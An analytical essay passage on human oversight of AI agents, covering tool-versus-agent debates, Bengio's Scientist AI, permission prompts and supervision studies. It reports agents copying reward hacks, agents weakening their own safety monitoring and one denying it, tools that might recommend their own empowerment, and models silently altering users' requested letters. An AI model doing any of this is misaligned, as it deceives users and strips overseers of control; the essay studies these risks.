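Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat helped, but 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. The effect also carried over to new problems, where agents cheated 70% of the time if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their earlier record was empty.

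When a manager delegates to a team of agents and relies on a reviewer to catch mistakes, other agents may read and copy a cheat before the reviewer rejects it. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record might prevent some of this copying.

### Reading instructions too widely

Users may encounter overeager agents more often than agents that cheat. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model classified 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody verified the incidents, and people presumably notice that an agent did too much more easily than that it faked a result. The collection also can't show how common either problem is, because it doesn't count the tasks that went well. About 79% of the reported incidents did negligible or minor harm, while 3.4%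 did severe or irreversible harm.

In a more worrying case, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone intended, and had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks. One of the agents later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

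Under Horvitz's rule, these agents should have asked even if they thought the instructions probably covered the change, because a mistake about safety monitoring does far more harm than a question. In an assistance game, an agent with a reasonable estimate of its own error would also ask. But both models rest on the assumption that the person can see what the agent proposes. When an agent weakens the monitoring first and then gives a false account of it, the people in charge lose the information they would need to correct it.

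## Whether a system that only advises is safer than one that acts

OpenAI's agents could weaken the company's safety monitoring because they had the power to change it. If they had only been able to recommend changes, a person would have had to make them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that even very capable AI could work this way. His argument was part of a critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), a research group that wanted to build a powerful AI agent with goals that are good for people. A reader reposted that part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

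### Calculating a plan without carrying it out

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He argued as follows:

1. Planning software first works out which action would score highest on some measure, such as travel time.
2. In practically all existing software, programmers can separate that calculation from whatever comes next.
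3. They can therefore write a second step that displays the result instead of carrying it out.
4. A program like this isn't trying to bring anything about, so it has no motive to trick the person reading the result.

His contrast between a tool and an agent takes two lines of instructions for each. $P$ is the measure and $D$ is the data the system already has:

| | Tool | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
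| Step 1 | Work out which action $A$ would maximise $P$, given $D$ | Work out which action $A$ would maximise $P$, given $D$ |
| Step 2 | Summarise the calculation for the user, including $A$, its likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions | Carry out $A$ |

A tool could still misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate manipulation. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. He thought people should by default picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, as such a tool. He also thought people could use the tool to help design a safe agent later.

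Karnofsky had tried the idea out a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, who argues for supervised delegation. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Tallinn objects that the arrangement is unstable because someone could connect the tool to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the next action and then carries that action out. In his example, the program queries the tool about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

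Karnofsky agreed that a powerful tool would be enormously dangerous, mainly because it would help its user get whatever they wanted. But he replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless somebody connects it to the car, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Driverless taxis now use roughly this kind of connection between navigation software and a car.

### Four unsolved parts of a short program

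Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He started from a short program that Karnofsky had sketched for Tallinn. It turns the user's request into a measure, predicts the outcome of every possible action, keeps the action with the highest score, and reports it. Yudkowsky called four of its components "magical", by which he meant that nobody had said how they would work:

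- *Understanding the user's aim.* The program needs a measure that captures what the user wants, which is also the hard part of building a safe agent.
- *Modelling the world.* It has to predict what each action would lead to.
- *Searching for plans.* No program can check every possible action. With a Rubik's Cube, a computer can work out the exact result of any sequence of moves, yet researchers needed decades to find a program that solves every position in at most 20. A tool that plans better than people would have to do original research of that kind.
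- *Explaining the result.* If a tool says that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted.

An agent also needs the first three parts, so displaying the plan instead of carrying it out removes only some of the work. Yudkowsky accepted that tool AI might be the right approach, but he denied that it was obviously right and thought that judging it would take the same skills as designing a safe agent.

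One remedy for the fourth problem is to have the tool favour plans and explanations that people will understand. Yudkowsky thought this would bring the danger back, because the tool would then have to predict how its reader will react and choose its words accordingly. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The tool answers that he will unavoidably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and ends his life, which makes the report true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

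The theatre manager could run into a milder version. Suppose she asks for advice on selling tickets, and sells no extra tickets if she ignores the advice:

| What the tool could display | Extra tickets if she follows it | Chance she follows it | Expected extra tickets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Cut prices on Tuesdays" | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| "Falsely advertise 'last few seats'" | 100 | 20% | 20 |
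| "Use urgency messaging" (the same false advertisement) | 100 | 85% | 85 |

One kind of tool ranks plans by what would happen if she followed them, and describes them by a fixed rule. It puts the false advertisement first, in plain words, and she will probably reject it and cut her prices. Another kind ranks the possible messages by what would happen if she read them. It picks the euphemism. If $P(a)$ is the value of action $a$ and $m$ is a message, the first tool maximises $P(a)$ and the second maximises

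$$\sum_a \Pr(a \mid m)\,P(a)$$

Both tools can only display text. The second misleads her because its score depends partly on her reaction, even though nobody instructed it to deceive her.

### Summaries, and plans nobody wants to stop

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* imagines asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. Killing everyone would achieve this, and people would reject a plan described that way. But a real plan would consist of steps like running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, so people would depend on the tool's summary to learn what the steps would lead to.

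A tool's summary of a plan can leave out whatever its designers forgot to ask for, such as the plan's effect on people's autonomy. Designers can't fix this by having people pick the best of several summaries, because those people don't know what the summaries are supposed to describe. Designers could train the tool on toy problems and spot-check its work, but Armstrong doubts that good summaries of small plans show much about summaries of plans that would change the whole future.

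Armstrong also points out that a tool's plan would fail if it began with an obvious murder, because the people carrying it out would stop partway through, whereas an agent could carry out the plan itself. Keeping people involved is therefore an advantage, but Armstrong thinks a capable tool would respond by proposing plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

The best plan an advisory tool can recommend may be to give the tool agency. Almost any goal is easier to reach with the help of a superintelligent AI, and the tool is such an AI, so it might recommend removing its own restrictions or building an agent. Armstrong concludes that a tool is slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much".

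His worry about seductive plans applies only if the tool takes people's reactions into account, like the one that chose "urgency messaging". The other two are harder to avoid. A tool with a fixed display rule can still omit something important, and it can recommend an agent without misleading anyone, because an agent is often the quickest way to get something done.

### Karnofsky's answer

In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky suggested fixing the display rule in advance. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it, and answer questions about its effects using fixed procedures that don't optimise anything. It would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would study the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. They would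 automate more only once the program reliably produced good policies. Karnofsky preferred this to proving an agent safe before running it, because developers could learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI has no readable reasoning to print. It predicts by combining a huge range of programs, none of which has to describe the world in terms people would recognise. A procedure that lists a plan's effects also has to select which ones to include, because it could never finish listing them all. If a plan frees up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music, a tool without information that people value music may leave that out.

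Karnofsky answered that ordinary software handles such problems all the time. He couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but he can get what he needs from the route map. Yudkowsky thought the analogy proved little, since everyone in these debates has a favourite one. As a counterexample, he gave the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest for recommending films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to explain than Google Maps. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good interfaces for understanding it, and the exchange ended there.

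The fixed display rule handles the terminal diagnosis well, because a tool that follows it never searches for the answer with the most useful effect on the patient. It doesn't help with the music, and it requires programmers to keep the planning and the wording separate, which is hard in a language model because one trained network does both.

### Advice that leaves the user few choices

Google Maps is a convincing example partly because it gives the driver control as well as advice. The driver sets the destination, rules out motorways, compares routes and can turn back at the next junction. This control makes it a steerable instrument, and the driver can easily check its advice against the road. A chatbot that recommends one complete plan for saving the theatre also advises without acting, but the manager can do little more than accept or reject the plan.

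An image model that paints inside a mask, on the other hand, acts immediately and is still easy to steer. Advising and steering are therefore separate properties:

| | User makes the consequential choices | System makes most of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System only advises | Google Maps | Chatbot that recommends one complete plan |
| System acts | Image model with a mask | The agent that emailed a professor unasked |

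When a system only advises, a person has a chance to stop its mistakes before they do harm. This works well if she can recognise the mistake, as with an unwanted email, but much less well if the mistake is hard to see, as in a DNA sequence.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Karnofsky assumed that software has no goals unless somebody writes them in. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks current training gives models goals by accident. Models first learn to imitate text written by people, who have goals, and developers then reward them for answers that people approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the result *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Bengio writes in *Introducing LawZero* that he founded the nonprofit in response to evidence that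 leading models deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves.

In 2025, he and colleagues proposed an alternative called *Scientist AI*, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no stake in what people did with the estimates. Its task is more modest than that of Karnofsky's tool, which was supposed to find the best plan.

The design begins with *contextualised* training data. Software marks each record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as something somebody said. For example, if the Flat Earth Society's website says the Earth is accelerating upwards, the software would record this as a claim the society made in 2025. The system can then learn from the text without treating it as true or imitating it. Users can also ask whether a statement is true, rather than what a person would say about it. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive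 Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

Training then aims at a probability that depends only on the data and on a starting assumption. If $P_0$ is the *prior*, the probabilities before the system has seen any data, and $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ records, the target for a statement $y$ in context $x$ is

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

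Developers may penalise the predictor for departing from this target, but they must not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its answers. The predictor can still forecast the consequences of actions, including publishing its own forecast.

The terminal diagnosis shows why that rule matters. Suppose a patient will give up treatment and die if he is told that death is certain, but will get treatment and have a 10% chance of dying if he is told that his risk is 10%. Both forecasts are accurate. If developers kept whichever predictor had the best record after release, they would favour the one that makes the deadly forecast, because it is nearly always right. Bengio and colleagues forbid this selection. Separate code, which people can inspect, picks between forecasts that would each prove accurate, and it may choose the less harmful one.

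For difficult questions, the design uses an *Explainer* to propose statements that might bear on the answer, such as the steps of a proof, and a *Predictor* to judge how likely each is to be true. The system averages over several sets of proposals. If the question involves something a person claimed, the Explainer must include the claim itself among its proposals. The user can read the statements along with the final probability, which partly addresses Yudkowsky's problem of explanation.

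Finally, a *guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of some harm if an answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would withhold an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, because the log-odds rise by about 1.12. A guardrail can screen another AI's actions in the same way. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as a main use, along with helping scientists to generate hypotheses.

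### The main theorem

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues fix a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. They then sort all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the honest target. Two numbers matter:

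- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The theorem holds because the dangerous share in each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all bands can't be larger, even if training moves predictors from band to band. If the worst band starts with one dangerous predictor in a million and training multiplies that share by up to 100, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000. If training can multiply it by a million, the bound rises to 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

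The conclusion therefore depends on how small the two numbers are. The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

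Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but without independence the share can change enormously. If a single misunderstanding, such as treating flattery as harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1% instead of $10^{-20{,}000}$. They acknowledge that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, and reply that it should be rare and that training doesn't specifically encourage it. That is plausible for elaborate plots, but less so for simple mistakes that happen to help such a plot.

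The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small depends on the training rule. Since developers never reward a predictor for its effects on the world, training doesn't directly select for dangerous predictors. It might still favour them by accident, if whatever makes a predictor dangerous also makes it easier to train. The theorem assumes without proof that this accidental effect is limited.

### What the safety case leaves open

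The guardrail also has to be good enough when the predictor is perfectly honest. Many answers that each add a little risk could together create a large one, and honest probabilities can be wrong if the data don't reveal a hazard. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior and the data are neutral, and that an honest predictor behind the guardrail stays within the limit. Somebody also has to define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve alignment, though they think a rougher one is enough for a guardrail.

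The July 2026 paper reports no experiments. It gives requirements for contextualising data but no finished method, and nobody can calculate $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many among predictors with similar errors, but finding none wouldn't establish it. Random networks that already predict well are also so uncommon that a fair sample would be very hard to get. Easier tests include checking whether a system still distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" when the wording or language changes.

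LawZero's announcement somewhat overstates the result when it describes a mathematical argument that the danger is "extremely small" under clear conditions. The mathematics shows that the danger is small if two other quantities are small, but the argument that they are small is informal. LawZero does add that this isn't an absolute guarantee, and that it doesn't cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

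That last exclusion raises the same problem as Tallinn's master program. Bengio and colleagues say that a system can be an agent even if the predictor inside it is not. LawZero is now researching such agents itself.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. Those changes could still be expensive, because the design in the paper doesn't start from an existing language model. Critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice, and they worry that it will arrive too late to matter because leading models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

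### How the 2012 predictions fared

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* identifies one relatively concrete prediction, Karnofsky's claim that AGI should be pictured as a tool by default. This seemed right for a few years, when language models trained to predict text could translate, write programs and answer questions in many fields, and their only output was text. Yudkowsky had suspected that even using language might require reasoning about consequences, but these models became remarkably capable without anyone giving them a goal in the world.

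Developers then connected the models to programs that request the next action, carry it out and return the result. Tallinn had warned of something very close to this in 2011, although companies also trained the models specifically for such work. So Karnofsky was right that calculating can be separated from acting, since the same model can display a command or run it, but developers could undo that separation just as easily.

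Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety. He underestimated the ordinary commercial reasons for building agents. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without human approval, from factory robots to the system that adjusts a car's fuel mixture, because human advice is usually not worth getting. The writer Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would outcompete tools for similar reasons.

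The claim that a system which only displays results has no motive to mislead has held up worst. Some chatbots flatter their users even though they only display text. They do this because developers rewarded answers that people liked, so the score depended on the reader's reaction, much as in the terminal diagnosis example. Yudkowsky and Armstrong had imagined this happening while a tool searched for a plan, but with chatbots it happened during training.

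In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky recalled thinking that the difference between tools and agents might explain why AI experts weren't worried, and abandoning that view as he got to know the field. His advice to run systems, study what they propose and automate more only after consistently good results has held up better. Developers did learn about their models' flattery and cheating by running them, but they often let the models send email before getting consistently good results.

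## What user control can and cannot guarantee

A user can follow bad advice, and she can also choose every detail of a poster herself and end up with a bad one. Fine-grained control therefore guarantees alignment only if some further conditions hold. The argument needs five premises:

1. *Coverage.* The controls cover every consequential choice.
2. *Preview.* The user sees the effect of each choice before it is final.
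3. *Undo.* She can reverse her mistakes.
4. *Judgement.* She judges the effects correctly.
5. *Independence.* The system doesn't shape that judgement.

If all five hold, the user is guaranteed that the finished work contains no consequential choice she would reject by her own standards. She had a control for every such choice, saw its effect in time, judged it correctly, and could refuse the result if all else failed. The work may still be far from the best the system could have made, because refusing bad posters doesn't produce a good one. The guarantee also protects only the user, since a theatre manager who wants to fool the public will approve a poster that falsely advertises "last few seats".

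The undo premise matters because previews are incomplete, so even someone who judges every preview correctly may need to reverse something. The manager can see a poster before she prints it, but not how people will react to it. If they find it tasteless, she can at least take it down.

When one premise fails and the others hold, some protection usually remains:

| Premise that fails | Example | What the manager still has |
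| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The system picks the paper, and she has no control for it | Protection for the choices that do have controls |
| Preview | The system orders 200 posters without showing her the design | A chance to cancel the order |
| Undo | The printer accepts no cancellations | Protection from any mistake she spots in the preview |
| Judgement | She overlooks a wrong date in the preview | Assurance that nothing goes to print without her approval |
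| Independence | The system persuades her that "last few seats" is normal marketing | The same assurance, though her approval is no longer good evidence that the poster serves her |

### Form, conduct and purpose

Even when the manager's judgement fails, nobody prints a poster without her approval. This guarantee is worth having, but it differs from the one the full argument promises. A guarantee about *form* means that a system produces only permitted outputs, one about *conduct* means that it takes no action the user hasn't approved, and one about *purpose* means that the result serves the user.

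Guarantees about form require none of the five premises. A hard control, such as software that restores the original pixels outside a mask, works even when the user isn't paying attention. Hard controls can also constrain a delegated agent. For example, the Kasbah agents that Maes described in 1997 could not sell a CD below the owner's minimum price. Guarantees about form are therefore no reason to prefer an instrument to an agent. They also cover only what a program can check. Software can compare the date on a poster with the date in the booking system, but it can't easily tell whether the poster is misleading.

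Conduct requires the system to stop for approval before each consequential action, but it doesn't require the user to judge well. When students told OpenClaw to write and send an email to a professor, it sent the message without showing them the draft. Pochampally and colleagues found that the students' trust in the agent averaged 3.10 out of 5 for that task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four. Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews.

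Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it unless software enforces it. *Babysitting AI Agents* sorts 6,623 complaints from Reddit into 23 kinds of failure. In 11.5% of the complaints, the agent departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved. One user complained that after they approve a plan, the agent quietly does something else.

A single approval can also cover more than the user realises. When the students asked OpenClaw for a two-day schedule, it also saved the schedule as a file, which surprised eight of them. Saving a file is harmless, but approving a script may authorise hundreds of actions at once.

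Users often remove the approval step themselves. By June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written rules that approve some commands in advance, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

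A delegated agent acts without asking, so its user can't have the full guarantee about conduct, but the user can still limit what the agent can do. An agent with no access to the print shop account can't order posters, however badly it misreads its instructions.

Within those limits, a second AI system can screen the agent's actions. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. A classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic calls the strictest rules "hard denies", but the classifier still has to recognise a forbidden action before it can block it, so these are soft controls. The company acknowledges that the system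 doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Guaranteeing that the result serves the user's purpose requires all five premises. A poster can stay within every limit and have the manager's approval at each step, yet still put audiences off. Controls give her more opportunities to notice a problem, but not the knowledge to recognise it. A delegated agent can't guarantee that the result serves her either, although it may know something she doesn't, such as that opening night clashes with a football final. In the off-switch game, the machine benefits from deferring to a person only while the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Similarly, a user with poor judgement might get better posters from a good agent than from a perfect instrument.

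| Guarantee | Steerable instrument | Delegated agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Yes, for anything software can check | Yes, with the same checks |
| Conduct | Yes, if software stops for approval before every consequential action | Only for actions outside its permissions |
| Purpose | No, unless all five premises hold | No, but tests can show how often it goes wrong |

The advantage of an instrument is therefore that it offers stronger guarantees about how it behaves. Whether it also serves its user better depends largely on how well people judge what they see.

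### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known reasons for doubt come from industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automation can make the human operator's job harder:

- Designers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave the operator whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate.
- Operators lose skills they don't use. They have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.
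- Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
- A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions.
- The most successful automated systems rarely need a person, so their operators get the least practice and may need the most training.

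Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for people to check a computer that makes better decisions than they do. If the computer considers more factors than they can, and faster, they can't check in real time whether it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. The computer could slow down and use methods they can follow, but that may make it less efficient.

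Requiring people to do something doesn't ensure they pay attention. Some plants made operators log instrument readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who returns to a coding agent after an hour and finds a permission prompt has had no such preparation.

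One of Bainbridge's observations favours instruments. Operators who control a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the readings they use to control it, but may be as bad as anyone at noticing changes in other readings. A manager who has just placed the title will probably notice if it moves, but she may miss a changed price in the small print. If this carries over to AI, people should judge the choices they make themselves better than the ones they only approve.

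Bainbridge also knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual control at night unless managers stayed to stop them. People who use coding agents tend instead to leave the agent on automatic.

### How well people supervise agents

In early 2026 Claude Code asked for approval before every action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the time between the agent starting work and stopping.)

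Anthropic interprets this to mean that as users gain experience, they switch from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the times when a user should have interrupted and didn't. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among those who remained.

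An experiment that Anthropic published in August measured judgement more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

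The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), and its performance didn't decline over a session. The testers caught only six commands that it allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

These figures probably understate how carefully people check their own work, since the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic was also using the figures to justify a change to its product. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most commands are safe.

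Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Approving a plan is a bigger decision than approving a command and comes up less often, so users seem to give it more thought. But a high rejection rate doesn't show that they reject the right plans, and in an earlier experiment, people who could edit an agent's good plans made them worse on average.

*Babysitting AI Agents* suggests that people expect more serious failures to be harder to notice. In the study, 73 experienced users each read scenarios about five of the 23 kinds of failure, and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Across all 23 kinds, the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 means that one ranking exactly reverses the other. The failures that participants considered serious but hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions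 without asking, and reporting work the agent hadn't done.

These ratings are only people's predictions of what they would notice. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only considered it plausible, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the correlation. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. But the study also gives a reason not to rely on users' memories instead. When the researchers asked for an example of an agent failing them, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of the relevant sort. None mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it.

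Showing users more doesn't necessarily help. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Each person spent up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks, such as planning a holiday, making slides or budgeting $2,000 for personal development. Participants were generally impressed, even when they couldn't finish the task.

The agents acted as though users already trusted them, without giving users good reason to, and produced more messages than people could comfortably follow. Manus, for example, displayed a detailed log of everything it did on its computer. Such a log makes more effects visible but leaves less time to judge each one, so a more detailed preview can make users' judgement worse. Both products have changed since, and Shome and colleagues chose tasks they knew to be simple, so the study provides little evidence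 about how people supervise long or difficult work.

### The chance of missing a bad step

Even a careful supervisor will miss something if there are enough steps. Let $b$ be the share of steps that are bad, $c$ the share of bad steps she catches, and $n$ the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that she misses at least one bad step is

$$1 - \big(1 - b(1-c)\big)^n$$

Suppose an agent takes 500 steps to build the theatre's booking system. If 2% of the steps are bad and the manager catches 90% of those, the chance that any given step is bad and gets past her is $0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002$. Over the whole job, the chance of missing at least one is

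$$1 - 0.998^{500} \approx 0.63$$

She has a 63% chance of missing at least one bad step, even though she catches nine out of ten. If she caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, she would miss between eight and nine on average. To bring the chance of missing any below 5%, she would have to catch about 99.5% of them.

The manager could instead review fewer steps. In February Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, four of the 500 steps would be irreversible. If she checked only those four, and again 2% of steps were bad and she caught 90% of the bad ones, her chance of missing a bad one among them would be about 0.8%. The other 496 steps would contain about ten bad ones, but she could reverse those once she found them.

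This calculation is optimistic. Somebody has to identify the four steps, and Anthropic's estimate came from an AI model's classifications. Irreversible steps may also go wrong more often than others. Real mistakes aren't independent either. If the agent misunderstands which seats are wheelchair spaces, it might make thirty related errors, and the manager could fix them all by spotting the misunderstanding or miss them all by overlooking it. Still, the calculation is a good argument for asking people about a few consequential choices rather than every command.

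### When the system shapes the user's judgement

A user's judgement can also fail because the system has changed what she wants. People's goals are partly unsettled, and both good advice and manipulation can change them. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody has found a principled way to tell the two apart. An AI could avoid shutdown by disabling the shutdown button or by talking its supervisor out of pressing it. In the second case the button still works and the supervisor makes the final choice, but most people would say that she had lost control.

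Byrnes considers several possible tests for manipulation and finds problems with each:

- *Compare what the person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing.* True information also changes what people want, so this test would count honest advice as interference.
- *Compare it with what she would conclude after unlimited time to reflect.* Byrnes takes this idea seriously but doesn't know how to train an AI to care about something so abstract.
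- *Require the AI not to aim at any particular change in what she wants.* This fits ordinary intuitions well. But an AI that explains something difficult has to care whether she understands it, and understanding can change her goals.
- *Have the AI learn which kinds of influence people approve of.* A capable AI could gradually change what people approve of.

Byrnes is concerned with future AI whose motivations resemble those of a human brain. Ordinary instruments do much better than such AI on the test about aims. The program may influence the manager's taste by making some designs easier than others, but no part of it, including the mask and slider, was trained to change what she wants. A recommender tuned for clicks, or a chatbot trained on users' approval, is harder to defend on this test. Whether the independence premise holds depends on what developers trained the system to do, and finer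 controls won't make it hold for a manipulative system.

*When History Overrides Intent* tested how much protection the final choice gives. In the experiment, 360 participants imagined they had invested $10,000 in a startup. They worked with an AI assistant, whose replies the researcher had scripted, on a letter recommending the startup to other investors. After another investor withdrew money, all the participants chose to withdraw too and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

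For 60 of the participants, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and didn't mention the change. They could read the whole letter, then send it, ask for changes or hold it back. Forty-five (75%) sent the suspension letter, seven sent a cancellation letter and eight sent nothing. In another group of 60, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter they had requested, and 53 sent it.

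Participants who got the altered letter reported little pressure. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.57, compared with 2.52 in the group that got the letter they had asked for. When the assistant instead argued openly with people before writing anything, only 47% to 60% sent a letter, but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

The experiment can't fully separate a failure of judgement from a change of mind. Of the 45 participants who sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel, so they had probably overlooked the change. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend. Some may have changed their minds because of the letter, but others might have done so anyway, since 43% of those who got the correct letter ended up wanting to suspend, compared with 70% of everyone who got the altered one. The investment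 was imaginary, and participants couldn't edit the letter directly, as they could have in a word processor.

Real models also make unrequested changes. In a separate test, six models discussed an executive's decision to remove an employee, and the executive then reversed it and asked for a letter or announcement. Of the 197 documents the models delivered, 71 (36%) contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies or softer wording. In a harder test, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email to the board. Only nine of 90 responses carried out that decision, while 36 replaced it with a pause, a delay or a plan to go public later. The other 45 withheld the email. Several of these models now have successors, which may behave differently.

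*When History Overrides Intent* recommends that a system disclose, outside the document, any important departure from an instruction and get explicit approval for it. This would help, but a model won't disclose a departure it doesn't detect. Separate software that compared the letter with the instruction would be a better safeguard. The manager needs this safeguard less in a layout program, because the words on the poster are the ones she typed.

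### Users with bad aims

Even if all five premises hold, they protect only the user. An instrument that follows every instruction helps a ticket forger just as well as it helps a theatre manager, and improving its controls also helps the forger make better forgeries.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of steerability. *Authorised steerability* is how reliably a system's builders and users can get the behaviour they intend, and *unauthorised steerability* is how easily attackers can get behaviour the developer has disallowed. Safety requires high authorised steerability, so that people can stop or correct a system, and security requires low unauthorised steerability.

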